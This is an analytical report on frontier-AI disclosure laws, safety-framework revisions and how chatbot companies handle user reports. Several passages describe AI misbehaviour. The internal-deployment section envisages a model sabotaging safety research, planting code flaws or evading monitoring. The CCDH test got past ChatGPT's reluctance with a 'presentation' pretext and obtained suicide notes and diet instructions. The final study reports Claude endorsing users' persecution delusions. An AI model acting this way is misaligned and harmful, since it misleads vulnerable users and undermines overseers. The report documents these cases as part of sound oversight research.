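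## Rules on publishing safety tests and on offering a way to report

Until recently, developers published safety frameworks and system cards voluntarily or because they had promised to. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now made versions of these documents mandatory for the most advanced models. Separate rules cover user reports, and lawmakers wrote several of them with websites and social media in mind.

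### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any "frontier developer", which the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as one that has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers have additional duties if they and their affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

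These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and manage the risks of models they use internally.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement.

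SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers only a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Anthropic could therefore have left its election test and its tests on self-harm and political bias out of the Haiku 5.5 card without breaching the law.

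Even for catastrophic risks, the law requires only summaries. It encourages but does not require developers to match the industry's best practice, and it sets no minimum for details such as the number of questions or the grading method. A card could probably comply while meeting few of the criteria in the STREAM checklist.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent danger to life, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can't obtain these documents under the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office must give the legislature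 and governor an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Developers first decide what to remove themselves, and the law does not require anyone to check their decision.

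Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as large. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they also have to publish transparency reports.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The prohibition is better suited to false claims than to vague ones. For example, Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably survive a legal challenge, because the company's central estimate was below 2.

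### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions and requires nearly the same documents. Lawmakers weakened it before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

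New York gives its regulator more control than California does. Developers in New York can use an alternative schedule for reports on internal use only if a new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees, whereas developers in California choose their own. The office can also consider adding to the publication requirements through regulations, so it could require more detail about tests without a new law. Large developers will pay the office's costs and must file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years.

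The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an annual independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as a notable difference from the California and New York laws. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act.

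Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the state the same redacted copy, so officials may see little more than the public does.

The audit checks whether the company obeyed the Act, including its duty to follow its own framework. An auditor could confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without judging whether the tests were good. This limited task fits Ajeya Cotra's concern that auditors need settled claims to verify. Developers will still choose and pay their auditors, so auditors will still have an interest in being rehired the following year, despite the rule on payments.

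Illinois also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. This could help researchers such as Reuel and colleagues, who had to collect results from many sources, but only if the summaries include the test settings.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, including by red teaming, and to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It does not require developers to publish the test results.

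Developers can comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* or by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the code's safety chapter, which concerns only the small number of companies with systemic-risk models (European Commission, *GPAI code of practice*). Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

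Signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards. European officials may therefore see much more than readers of a system card. The code also covers the quality of evaluations in more detail than the American laws do. Evaluations should be valid and reproducible, and should draw out a model's full ability.

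| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, with incident reports also going to the attorney general | AI Office |
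| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the ownership statement and the whistleblower protections among the duties that begin in 2027. The Act gives no separate start date for transparency reports, which suggests that they also begin in 2027. That would be a year before developers must have the framework that the reports are supposed to summarise.

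### Voluntary promises

Several international agreements called for similar documents before these laws existed. The G7's October 2023 code of conduct calls on developers to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and encourages them to help users and outsiders report problems after release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

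The White House added another voluntary agreement, which has no legal force, on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the agreement, which calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

Companies largely assess their own compliance with these promises. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes the company's practices by topic and lists the related commitments under each description. For example, it lists the G7 code and the Seoul commitments under its account of system cards and risk reports. Readers would have to compare the hub with each agreement's text to find out whether Anthropic has met every clause.

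Breaking a voluntary promise mainly damages a company's reputation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its model card. In an August 2025 open letter, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it had kept them. No institution had the authority to decide who was right or to make Google publish the card sooner.

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but the developer decides what to promise in it. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other regulations, and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Breaking the scaling policy alone might not lead to a penalty, but false statements about it could still violate the law's ban on misleading claims.

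A company can also rewrite a promise instead of breaking it. SB 53 allows this, even if the new version is weaker, as long as the company publishes the new framework within 30 days of a material change and justifies the change.

### How much developers disclose when they rewrite their frameworks

Readers may not learn from the justification what has changed. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at Oxford, measured how many changes to safety frameworks a reader could learn about from the developer's own account, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu collected 43 versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions.

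A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what a test result would lead to. Zhu classified a material change as announced if someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. The change was partially announced if the account mentioned only the commitment or its general type, and silent otherwise.

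These categories give two rates of undisclosed changes. The strict rate is the share of material changes that were silent or partially announced, and the lenient rate is the share that were silent. For example, OpenAI made 42 material changes in its revision. It announced 18, partially announced 14 and made 10 silently, so its strict rate was (14 + 10)/42, or 57%, and its lenient rate was 10/42, or 24%.

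Developers published an account of the changes for eight of the 12 revisions. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, 64% were undisclosed on the strict measure and 30% on the lenient one. The other four were by xAI, which published no account of them, so Zhu left them out of both rates.

Developers weakened their commitments more often than they strengthened them. Excluding new commitments, 75% of material changes weakened, removed or relocated an existing commitment. The share is 70% if changes that both weakened and strengthened commitments are also excluded. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold partly by AI research progressing at about twice its 2020–2024 rate. It later removed that figure, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

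Weakened commitments were also undisclosed more often than strengthened ones (70% compared with 52% on the strict measure). This difference appeared in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, at least seven would show this difference about 4% of the time, so the pattern is probably not chance, though eight revisions are few. Zhu does not claim that companies hid the changes on purpose. The people who write an announcement may be more interested in what they have added.

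A marked-up copy, or redline, discloses changes much more completely. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions. Zhu traced one of these in full. It showed all five material changes, while the accompanying changelog and version history omitted two of them on the strict measure. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0. It explained at length why it was loosening its commitments but did not disclose 58 of the 86 material changes on the strict measure.

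The exact percentages depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%. The coding is also open to question. Claude models did the first round and all the independent checks, and Zhu, who had designed the study and was the only person to code the changes, settled the disputed cases. Two further Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or partially announced, but agreed in 94% of cases about whether it was silent. The lenient rate of 30% is therefore more dependable than the strict rate.

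Zhu found no sign that SB 53 had helped. The strict rate was 60% for revisions before 2026 and 67% for later ones. But 86 of the 239 later changes come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company does not treat as its framework under SB 53. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether companies obey the law.

The stronger criticism is that the law allows a company to justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. According to Zhu, the EU code requires signatories to send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, but a general description could satisfy that requirement too. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. This would take them little work, because they already know what they changed, and outside readers would not have to compare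 two long documents line by line.

### Models used only inside the company

The American laws require a transparency report when a developer makes a model available to others. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The public learned of Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 from a Risk Report, and SB 53 would not have required a transparency report for that model.

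*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that internally deployed models deserve scrutiny because companies increasingly use them to build their successors. A flawed or compromised model could tamper with safety research, insert weaknesses into code or corrupt the next model's training data, and an outsider who sees only released products would miss that risk.

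California and New York require summaries of the risks of internal use, and the EU code requires model reports to describe how a model has been used in developing and overseeing other models. Charnock and colleagues argue that existing rules do not specify what companies should disclose about these uses. They propose four kinds of information:

- Capabilities: how the internal model differs from public ones, its scores on relevant benchmarks, and the share of internal computing it uses.
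- Usage: what tasks it performs, how long it works without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Safety mitigations: how the company monitors the model, and whether staff have tried to make it evade that monitoring.
- Governance: who has access, which uses are prohibited, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

Some of this would be risky to publish. If a company revealed that it had shifted much of its computing power to internal research, its competitors might hurry to do the same. Details of a monitoring system could help a person or a misbehaving model get around it. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing broad summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. They concede that this would not protect a company from embarrassment if a regulator disliked what it saw.

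The proposal probably overestimates how much companies will agree to publish, given Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of its research. It is more persuasive as a guide to what regulators should request. For example, a state official who receives a quarterly summary could use the list to notice that a company had not said how many changes a human reviews.

### Reporting rules for chatbots

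The most detailed European rule on user reports is Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). It requires hosting services, which store information that users provide, to offer an easy electronic way to report illegal content. The service must confirm that it received the report, decide on it promptly and fairly, and tell the person the decision and how to challenge it. Breaches of the Act can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

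This rule is hard to apply to chatbots. A conversation that a user publishes through a shared link looks much like hosted content, but the service itself generates the replies in a private chat. The rule also covers only illegal content, and much harmful advice is legal. In the overview of its European report, Anthropic says that "some aspects" of claude.ai fall under the DSA but does not list them. The overview mentions blocking web addresses through Anthropic's search provider, which suggests that web search is one of them. A European user who receives dangerous medical advice in a private chat can't tell from the overview whether Anthropic is legally required to answer a complaint.

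Australia's standard for "designated internet services" (DIS), in force since December 2024, covers some generative AI services and deals with the most serious material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content. Services must give Australians a way to report such material and to complain about breaches of the standard. Anthropic's *Report a Concern* (2026) tells Australian users to start a report with the thumbs-down button. It also links to a complaint form and explains how to refer a matter to the eSafety Commissioner, the government's online safety regulator, which gives users recourse if the company does not respond. The page expands DIS as "Digital Industry Standard", so anyone who searches for the law under that name may struggle to find it.

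China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to AI services offered to the public. Providers must set up a convenient way to complain, publish their procedure and time limits, handle complaints promptly and report the outcome. Each provider sets its own time limits.

China has since added rules for human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). A December 2025 draft would have required a member of staff to take over a conversation if a user expressed a clear intention to attempt suicide. Such a duty does not depend on anyone sending a report, which a person in crisis is unlikely to do.

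Google requires Play store apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive content without leaving the app, and says developers should use these reports to improve their filters. The policy covers chatbot apps and image generators, but not chatbots used in a web browser. Google can remove apps that violate the policy from the store without going to court.

### Which rules require a response

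Google Play's rule requires developers to add a reporting button, but not to reply to the people who use it. The American laws require even less. Under them, a developer's transparency report must include a way to contact the developer. An email address would seem to be enough, and the laws don't require a reply either.

The three states also let the public report critical safety incidents directly to officials. Such an incident generally has to involve death, injury or a materially increased risk of catastrophe, so few complaints about a chatbot's responses would qualify. Officials must review reports from developers but do not have to review those from the public.

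The DSA and China's 2023 measures require companies to respond to user reports, so a company that never answered could break either one even if its reporting button worked. Neither guarantees that the company will change its model. It could take down a shared conversation after a valid complaint and leave the model just as likely to produce the same response for someone else.

The publication rules have a similar weakness. The state laws require a developer to summarise its tests truthfully, but they do not set a pass mark or a minimum number of questions. The EU code addresses the quality of tests, but the AI Office is better placed than the public to judge whether a company has met the code's standards.

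The DSA has a longer enforcement record than the new AI laws. Nobody can face a penalty under the New York or Illinois acts before 2027, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had made it unnecessarily difficult to report illegal content by adding steps and using confusing designs. Both services already had a reporting tool, so the Commission was objecting to how well it worked.

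## What happens to a user's report

A person who reports a chatbot's response sees a button, a form and perhaps a reply, but not how the company handles the report. The table shows how much OpenAI and Anthropic explain about a report on a response in a private chat. It is based on both companies' reporting instructions and moderation pages, and on Anthropic's privacy articles for Claude.

| Step | ChatGPT | Claude |
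|---|---|---|
| Finding the control | Documented: thumbs-down under the message, or a web form | Documented, but the instructions vary |
| Choosing a category | Partly documented: one safety category in the app, narrower choices on the web form | Not listed in the instructions |
| What the company receives | Not stated | Documented for ratings: the whole conversation |
| Who can read it | Documented in general terms: automated systems and trained reviewers | An older help page names the Trust and Safety team |
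| How long the company keeps it | Not stated | Documented for ratings: up to five years |
| How the company sorts it | Partly documented: company rules first, then the law | Not disclosed |
| What may follow | Documented as a list of possible actions | Documented in general terms |
| What the user hears | Partly documented: the outcome, "as appropriate" | Not disclosed |

### Finding the control

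ChatGPT's thumbs-down menu has a single "Safety or Legal concern" category, and users who choose it are then asked for more detail. Users can fill in a web form instead. Shared conversations, ads and GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT that users build) have their own report buttons, and OpenAI gives separate instructions for phones and the web.

The web form has more specific categories than the menu. Researchers who used it in September 2025 chose "Violence and self-harm" and then either "Suicide and self-harm" or "Eating disorders", according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*.

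The route for reports about Claude is harder to establish because Anthropic's help pages differ. In 2025, Anthropic said that thumbs-down reports went to its Trust and Safety team, and in March 2026 it was still directing Australian users to the same button. As of August 2026, the general help page doesn't mention the button. The page lists an email address for safety issues, a form for content that breaks Anthropic's usage policies or local law, and a "report" button on conversations that other users have shared.

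The general page does not withdraw the thumbs-down route, so all of these routes appear to be open. The form is for content that someone thinks Anthropic should remove or restrict, and the email address is for failures that staff can reproduce. The thumbs-down button is the quickest, but Anthropic's privacy articles describe what it collects as feedback and do not mention safety reports. A user with a serious concern would do better to submit the form or send an email as well.

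### What a rating sends to Anthropic

Anthropic says in both the consumer and business versions of *Is my data used for model training?* that it stores the entire related conversation when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If someone discusses a divorce, then asks about a medicine in the same conversation and gives that answer a thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the discussion of the divorce too. It leaves out raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied their contents into the chat.

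Anthropic separates a rating from the user's ID before using it, and does not combine it with the person's other conversations. This partly protects the user's privacy, although people often mention names, employers or illnesses in the conversation itself. The separation may also prevent staff from asking the user about a rating or explaining what they did about it. Anthropic does not say whether it makes an exception for ratings that report a danger.

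A user who submits a rating also gives Anthropic permission to analyse the conversation, use it for research and train models on it, as far as the law allows. Consumers can choose in their settings whether Anthropic trains on their chats, but its use of ratings does not depend on that choice. A person who has refused training therefore seems to permit it for any conversation they rate.

By default, Anthropic does not train on conversations from its commercial products, but it says it may do so if a user sends feedback. An employee could therefore make a confidential work discussion available for training by rating a response with one tap, which gives an employer a good reason to switch ratings off.

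The periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumer accounts.

| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| A chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| A chat that the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, without identifying details |
| A rating and the conversation stored with it | 5 years |
| A chat that automated systems flag as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years |
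| The safety scores for a flagged chat | Up to 7 years |

Anthropic can keep chats longer to meet legal requirements, resolve disputes or deal with violations. It doesn't say that deleting a chat also deletes the copy stored with a rating, so users should probably assume the copy remains.

Anthropic introduced the longer retention period for ratings with the changes announced in *Updates to our consumer terms*. People who declined to provide data for training kept a 30-day retention period for their other chats, but the five-year period applies to their feedback. Reporting a response with the thumbs-down button can therefore mean that a private conversation is kept for five years instead of 30 days, which few users are likely to expect.

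OpenAI's reporting instructions do not explain whether a report includes the whole conversation, how long the company keeps it or whether it can use it for training. A cautious user would have to check OpenAI's privacy documents before sending anything sensitive.

### Sorting and review

OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* shows that ChatGPT's search feature alone averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the European Union over the six months to 30 September 2026. If one in 10,000 of them sent a report each month, OpenAI would have to sort more than 18,000 reports a month from that region.

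OpenAI uses automated systems and "a trained team of experts" to review reports on ChatGPT, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. The company does not disclose what share of reports a person reads or how it decides which are urgent.

OpenAI's European report for 2024 says that the company first checks whether reported content breaks its own terms and policies. If it does not, and the person reporting it has alleged that it is illegal, OpenAI then considers the law. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that reviewers sometimes find a different violation from the one the user selected, and act on that instead. They close other reports without action because they find no violation.

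Anthropic publishes no comparable description of how it sorts reports. It reserves the right, after a warning, to stop processing notices from people who often send clearly unfounded ones. OpenAI also says it may act against people who misuse its complaints process.

The number of reports is a poor guide to which ones deserve attention. *Pattern 15C*, part of Microsoft's design guidance for AI products, warns that users' reports can reflect prejudice, as when people object to pictures of same-sex couples. A developer that changed its model whenever enough people complained could make it less fair. Microsoft recommends having a policy for acting on such feedback and a process for interpreting comments that software can't easily sort.

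### What the user hears back

Microsoft also advises developers to consider how to tell users that their feedback has arrived, how it will help and whether anything changes immediately. OpenAI promises part of this in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), where it says it will tell people, "as appropriate", whether it took enforcement action because of their report.

For British users, OpenAI aims to finish reviewing reports within 10 business days, though complicated ones may take longer. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026) adds that the company will follow up only if it needs more information or has more to share, so a user who has heard nothing after three weeks can't tell whether OpenAI has closed the report or hasn't read it yet.

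The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the European reporting form in September 2025. Its researchers opened a ChatGPT account in the name of a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. When ChatGPT was reluctant to answer, they sometimes said the material was for a presentation. ChatGPT's answers included fictional suicide notes and instructions for extremely low-calorie diets.

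The next day, the researchers reported each of the 20 most harmful responses separately. They checked the account's email for two weeks and received one reply, on the seventh day. The reply did not identify the report it was answering, address the problem of harmful responses or offer the user a way to take the matter further.

The result does not show that OpenAI ignores 95% of reports. All 20 came from one account on one day, so staff may have handled them together and sent a single reply. They may also have reviewed reports without answering them. Even if OpenAI meant its reply to cover all 20, a real 13-year-old could not have known that. CCDH tested the form a year ago, and a new test with reports from several accounts would better show how OpenAI responds now.

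### What a report can change

A report can lead to the removal of content that other people can see. OpenAI can, for example, disable the link to a shared conversation, block a search result or withdraw a GPT from its store. If only the user can see a response, there is nothing to take down.

A change to a filter could protect other users. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review reported websites and other content, then apply filters to help stop ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources. In *The Australian Online Safety Act*, OpenAI makes a broader commitment to help prevent offending web addresses or responses from reaching other users. In *Our Approach to User Safety*, Anthropic invites comments on its filters by email and says it expects these comments to play "a key role" in improvements. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic says it regularly updates its classifiers in response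 to how people use its models.

Neither company gives an example of a report that led to a particular change, but the CCDH test suggests how one might. Suppose several users report diet plans that ChatGPT wrote after someone claimed to be preparing a presentation. Staff could add requests with that excuse to a classifier's training examples, or set the classifier to block at a lower level of suspicion. The second change would be quicker, but it would also block more students who really were preparing a presentation.

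Training on the conversation could change the model itself. A thumbs-down only marks a response as poor, so the developer would usually also need a better response to compare it with, such as one that another user liked or one written by staff. Any improvement would appear only in a later version of the model. Anthropic says that it may train on rated conversations, but it does not say how many it uses or how many of those concern harm.

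Staff could also turn a report into a test. For the diet plans, they might remove personal details, write 50 requests that use the same excuse and add 50 legitimate questions about nutrition. They could then run the test before and after a fix, and again on each new model. This would be useful for longer than changing a filter, because they could check whether the problem had returned.

Anthropic based its election evaluation on patterns in real use, which is the best evidence that everyday use feeds into tests. But Anthropic can observe those patterns without user reports, so the evaluation does not show that reports contributed. OpenAI gave more direct evidence in 2022, when it said that biased images flagged by early users of DALL·E 2 had helped it develop and evaluate a fix, though it was referring to the flagged images as a group. In describing their reporting systems, neither company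 traces a published test to a particular user's report.

Developers could link a test to user reports without identifying anyone. They would only need to state in a system card that they added the test after user reports, and give the approximate number and date of those reports.

Finally, a report may lead the developer to act against an account. This makes sense when someone reports another person's shared conversation or GPT. In a private chat, the only account is that of the person reporting, whose own messages may break the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain in their reporting instructions whether staff might act on those messages. That uncertainty could deter people who deliberately pushed a chatbot into a dangerous answer, although their reports may be especially useful. Separating a rating from the user's ID, as Anthropic does, should reduce the risk to the user.

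### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes more about the accounts it bans than about the reports it receives. The table uses the published figures, which are rounded, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
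| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while the share of bans that led to an appeal hardly changed. Appeals succeeded more often, which may mean that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or that it became more willing to admit them. The number of reversals also understates the number of mistakes, because some wrongly banned people will have opened another account or switched to a different chatbot instead of appealing.

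None of these columns measures user reports. If 10,000 people reported dangerous medical advice and Anthropic fixed the problem, the number of bans might not change. The company could also ban thousands of accounts belonging to one spammer without receiving any reports.

Anthropic breaks down its figures by source for one harm, online child abuse. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects reports of such abuse. It attributes 12,614 of them to matches with known abuse images and 2,018 to a classifier that looks for new ones. A similar breakdown of bans, with a line for user reports, would show how often a user's report leads to action against an account, but it would leave out reports that improved the model.

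The main page of OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* also lacks a worldwide total for user reports. It lists the company's number of child-safety reports for the same six months (126,597) and its number of government requests for user data.

### User notices in the European reports

The Digital Services Act requires companies to publish how many notices of illegal content they receive and how long they take to act. OpenAI puts these figures in spreadsheets that follow a standard EU format. Its cover letter for 2025 explains how to read the spreadsheets but doesn't include a total or a response time.

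The number of notices in a category reflects what users alleged, whether or not reviewers confirmed it. A rise in reports of self-harm material could mean that ChatGPT was producing more of it, that users had become more likely to report it, or that more people were choosing that category by mistake.

OpenAI's response times can also mislead. For a broad category, OpenAI takes the median time for each subcategory and then the median of those medians, without weighting them by number of reports. Suppose one subcategory had 1,000 reports with a median of 200 hours, while two others had 10 reports each, with medians of 1 hour and 2 hours. OpenAI's method would give 2 hours for the whole category, even though about half of the reports took 200 hours or more.

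OpenAI uses "0 hours" to mean 30 minutes or less. It also counts each action separately, so removing a post and closing its author's account adds two actions for one piece of content. OpenAI explains both in the cover letter, but someone who opened only the spreadsheet could easily misread the figures.

OpenAI's report covers all of 2025 and includes ChatGPT, its search feature, GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. Anthropic's covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of claude.ai that the company considers subject to the law. In its overview, Anthropic says the data covers its own detection systems and the web addresses that its search provider blocked. The overview does not list user notices among the contents, and it gives no number of notices or response times.

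Figures for ChatGPT should become more frequent, because the European Commission has placed it under the DSA's stricter rules for very large services, which require a report every six months. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives January 2027 as the deadline for meeting those rules. Anthropic reported that its European user numbers for the six months to October 2025 were "well below" the 45 million threshold for that group.

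### Figures that would measure user reports

Australia's eSafety Commissioner has obtained more useful numbers from four companies that offer AI companions, which are chatbots designed for friendship or romance. It required the companies to answer questions about July to September 2025. The table, from eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, shows how many reports worldwide each company confirmed as breaches of its terms.

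| Service | Pornography | Child sexual exploitation | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 |
| Chai | 504 | 8 | 28 |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chub AI | Not in its terms | 47 | Not in its terms |

Character.AI confirmed about 23 times as many reports of self-harm material as Chai. It may have more users, a report button that is easier to find or more staff to check reports, so the difference does not show that it is 23 times as dangerous. A very low count can also be a bad sign. Nomi confirmed four reports in three months and had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. Chub AI could not confirm breaches where it had no rule, and all 47 of its reports came from specialist organisations rather than ordinary users.

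Character.AI and Chai said they removed reported images of child exploitation, self-harm or pornography and banned the account responsible. Chai told the regulator that it had upgraded its reporting system, or planned to, after receiving its questions.

These figures leave out reports that the companies rejected or never reviewed. To show how well a reporting system works, a developer would need to publish:

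- how many reports it received about its model's responses, separately from ordinary low ratings and complaints about other users;
- how many different problems those reports described, once staff had merged duplicates;
- what share a person read, and what share staff confirmed;
- how long reporters waited for a decision, including the slowest tenth of cases;
- what share of reporters received an answer;
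- how many confirmed reports led to removed content, a changed filter, training data, a new test, action against an account or no change;
- how many conversations took place in the same period.

The number of conversations matters because reports tend to increase as a product grows. If confirmed reports doubled from 500 to 1,000 while conversations rose from 10 million to 40 million, the rate would halve, from 50 per million to 25. The developer would still need to check whether users had become less willing to report.

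## What user reports catch and what they miss

Even with complete figures, a low number of user reports could mean that a model rarely causes harm, or that it mostly causes kinds of harm that users don't notice or don't complain about.

### Five conditions for a report

A harmful response normally leads to a report only if the user meets five conditions. Each condition excludes a different kind of harm.

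- The user sees the response. An AI agent that sorts someone's email overnight might send a private file to the wrong client while nobody is watching.
- The user recognises the harm. Someone who gets a confident but wrong answer about combining two medicines may have no reason to doubt it.
- The user did not want the response. A person who asks for ransomware and gets it will not complain.
- The user knows how to report it. People who use a model through another company's app may not know who developed it or where to send a complaint.
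- The user takes the trouble. Someone who gets an insulting reply may just rephrase the question and carry on.

Harm to other people often fails the first condition. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his girlfriend's messages prove that she is cheating, and it wrongly says they do. She suffers when he confronts her, but she never saw the conversation and may not know he used a chatbot. The man is unlikely to report the response because he thinks it helped him.

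Agents make harm harder for users to notice, even when the user is at the computer. An agent may take hundreds of steps and then summarise them in a paragraph. If the summary omits a harmful step, a user who reads only the summary won't know to report it.

Because a report requires all five conditions, losses at each stage compound. Suppose that 80% of affected users see a response, half of those recognise the harm, 70% of those did not want it, 60% of those know how to report it and 10% of those do so. The developer would receive reports of about 1.7% of cases. Teaching every user how to report would raise that only to 2.8%.

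### Conversations that could mislead users and still please them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide the best evidence on harm that users welcome or fail to recognise. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgements with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

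Claude models classified people's private conversations so that researchers would not have to read them. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as a mild risk to the user's beliefs, while confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as a severe one.

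The researchers found severe potential to distort beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Anthropic puts the severe rate at about one in 2,100 for moral judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. In some of the worst cases, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to endorse users' claims that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

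Claude's distortions were most often about the thoughts or character of other people, who had no chance to correct it. For example, it told a user that someone was clearly a narcissist.

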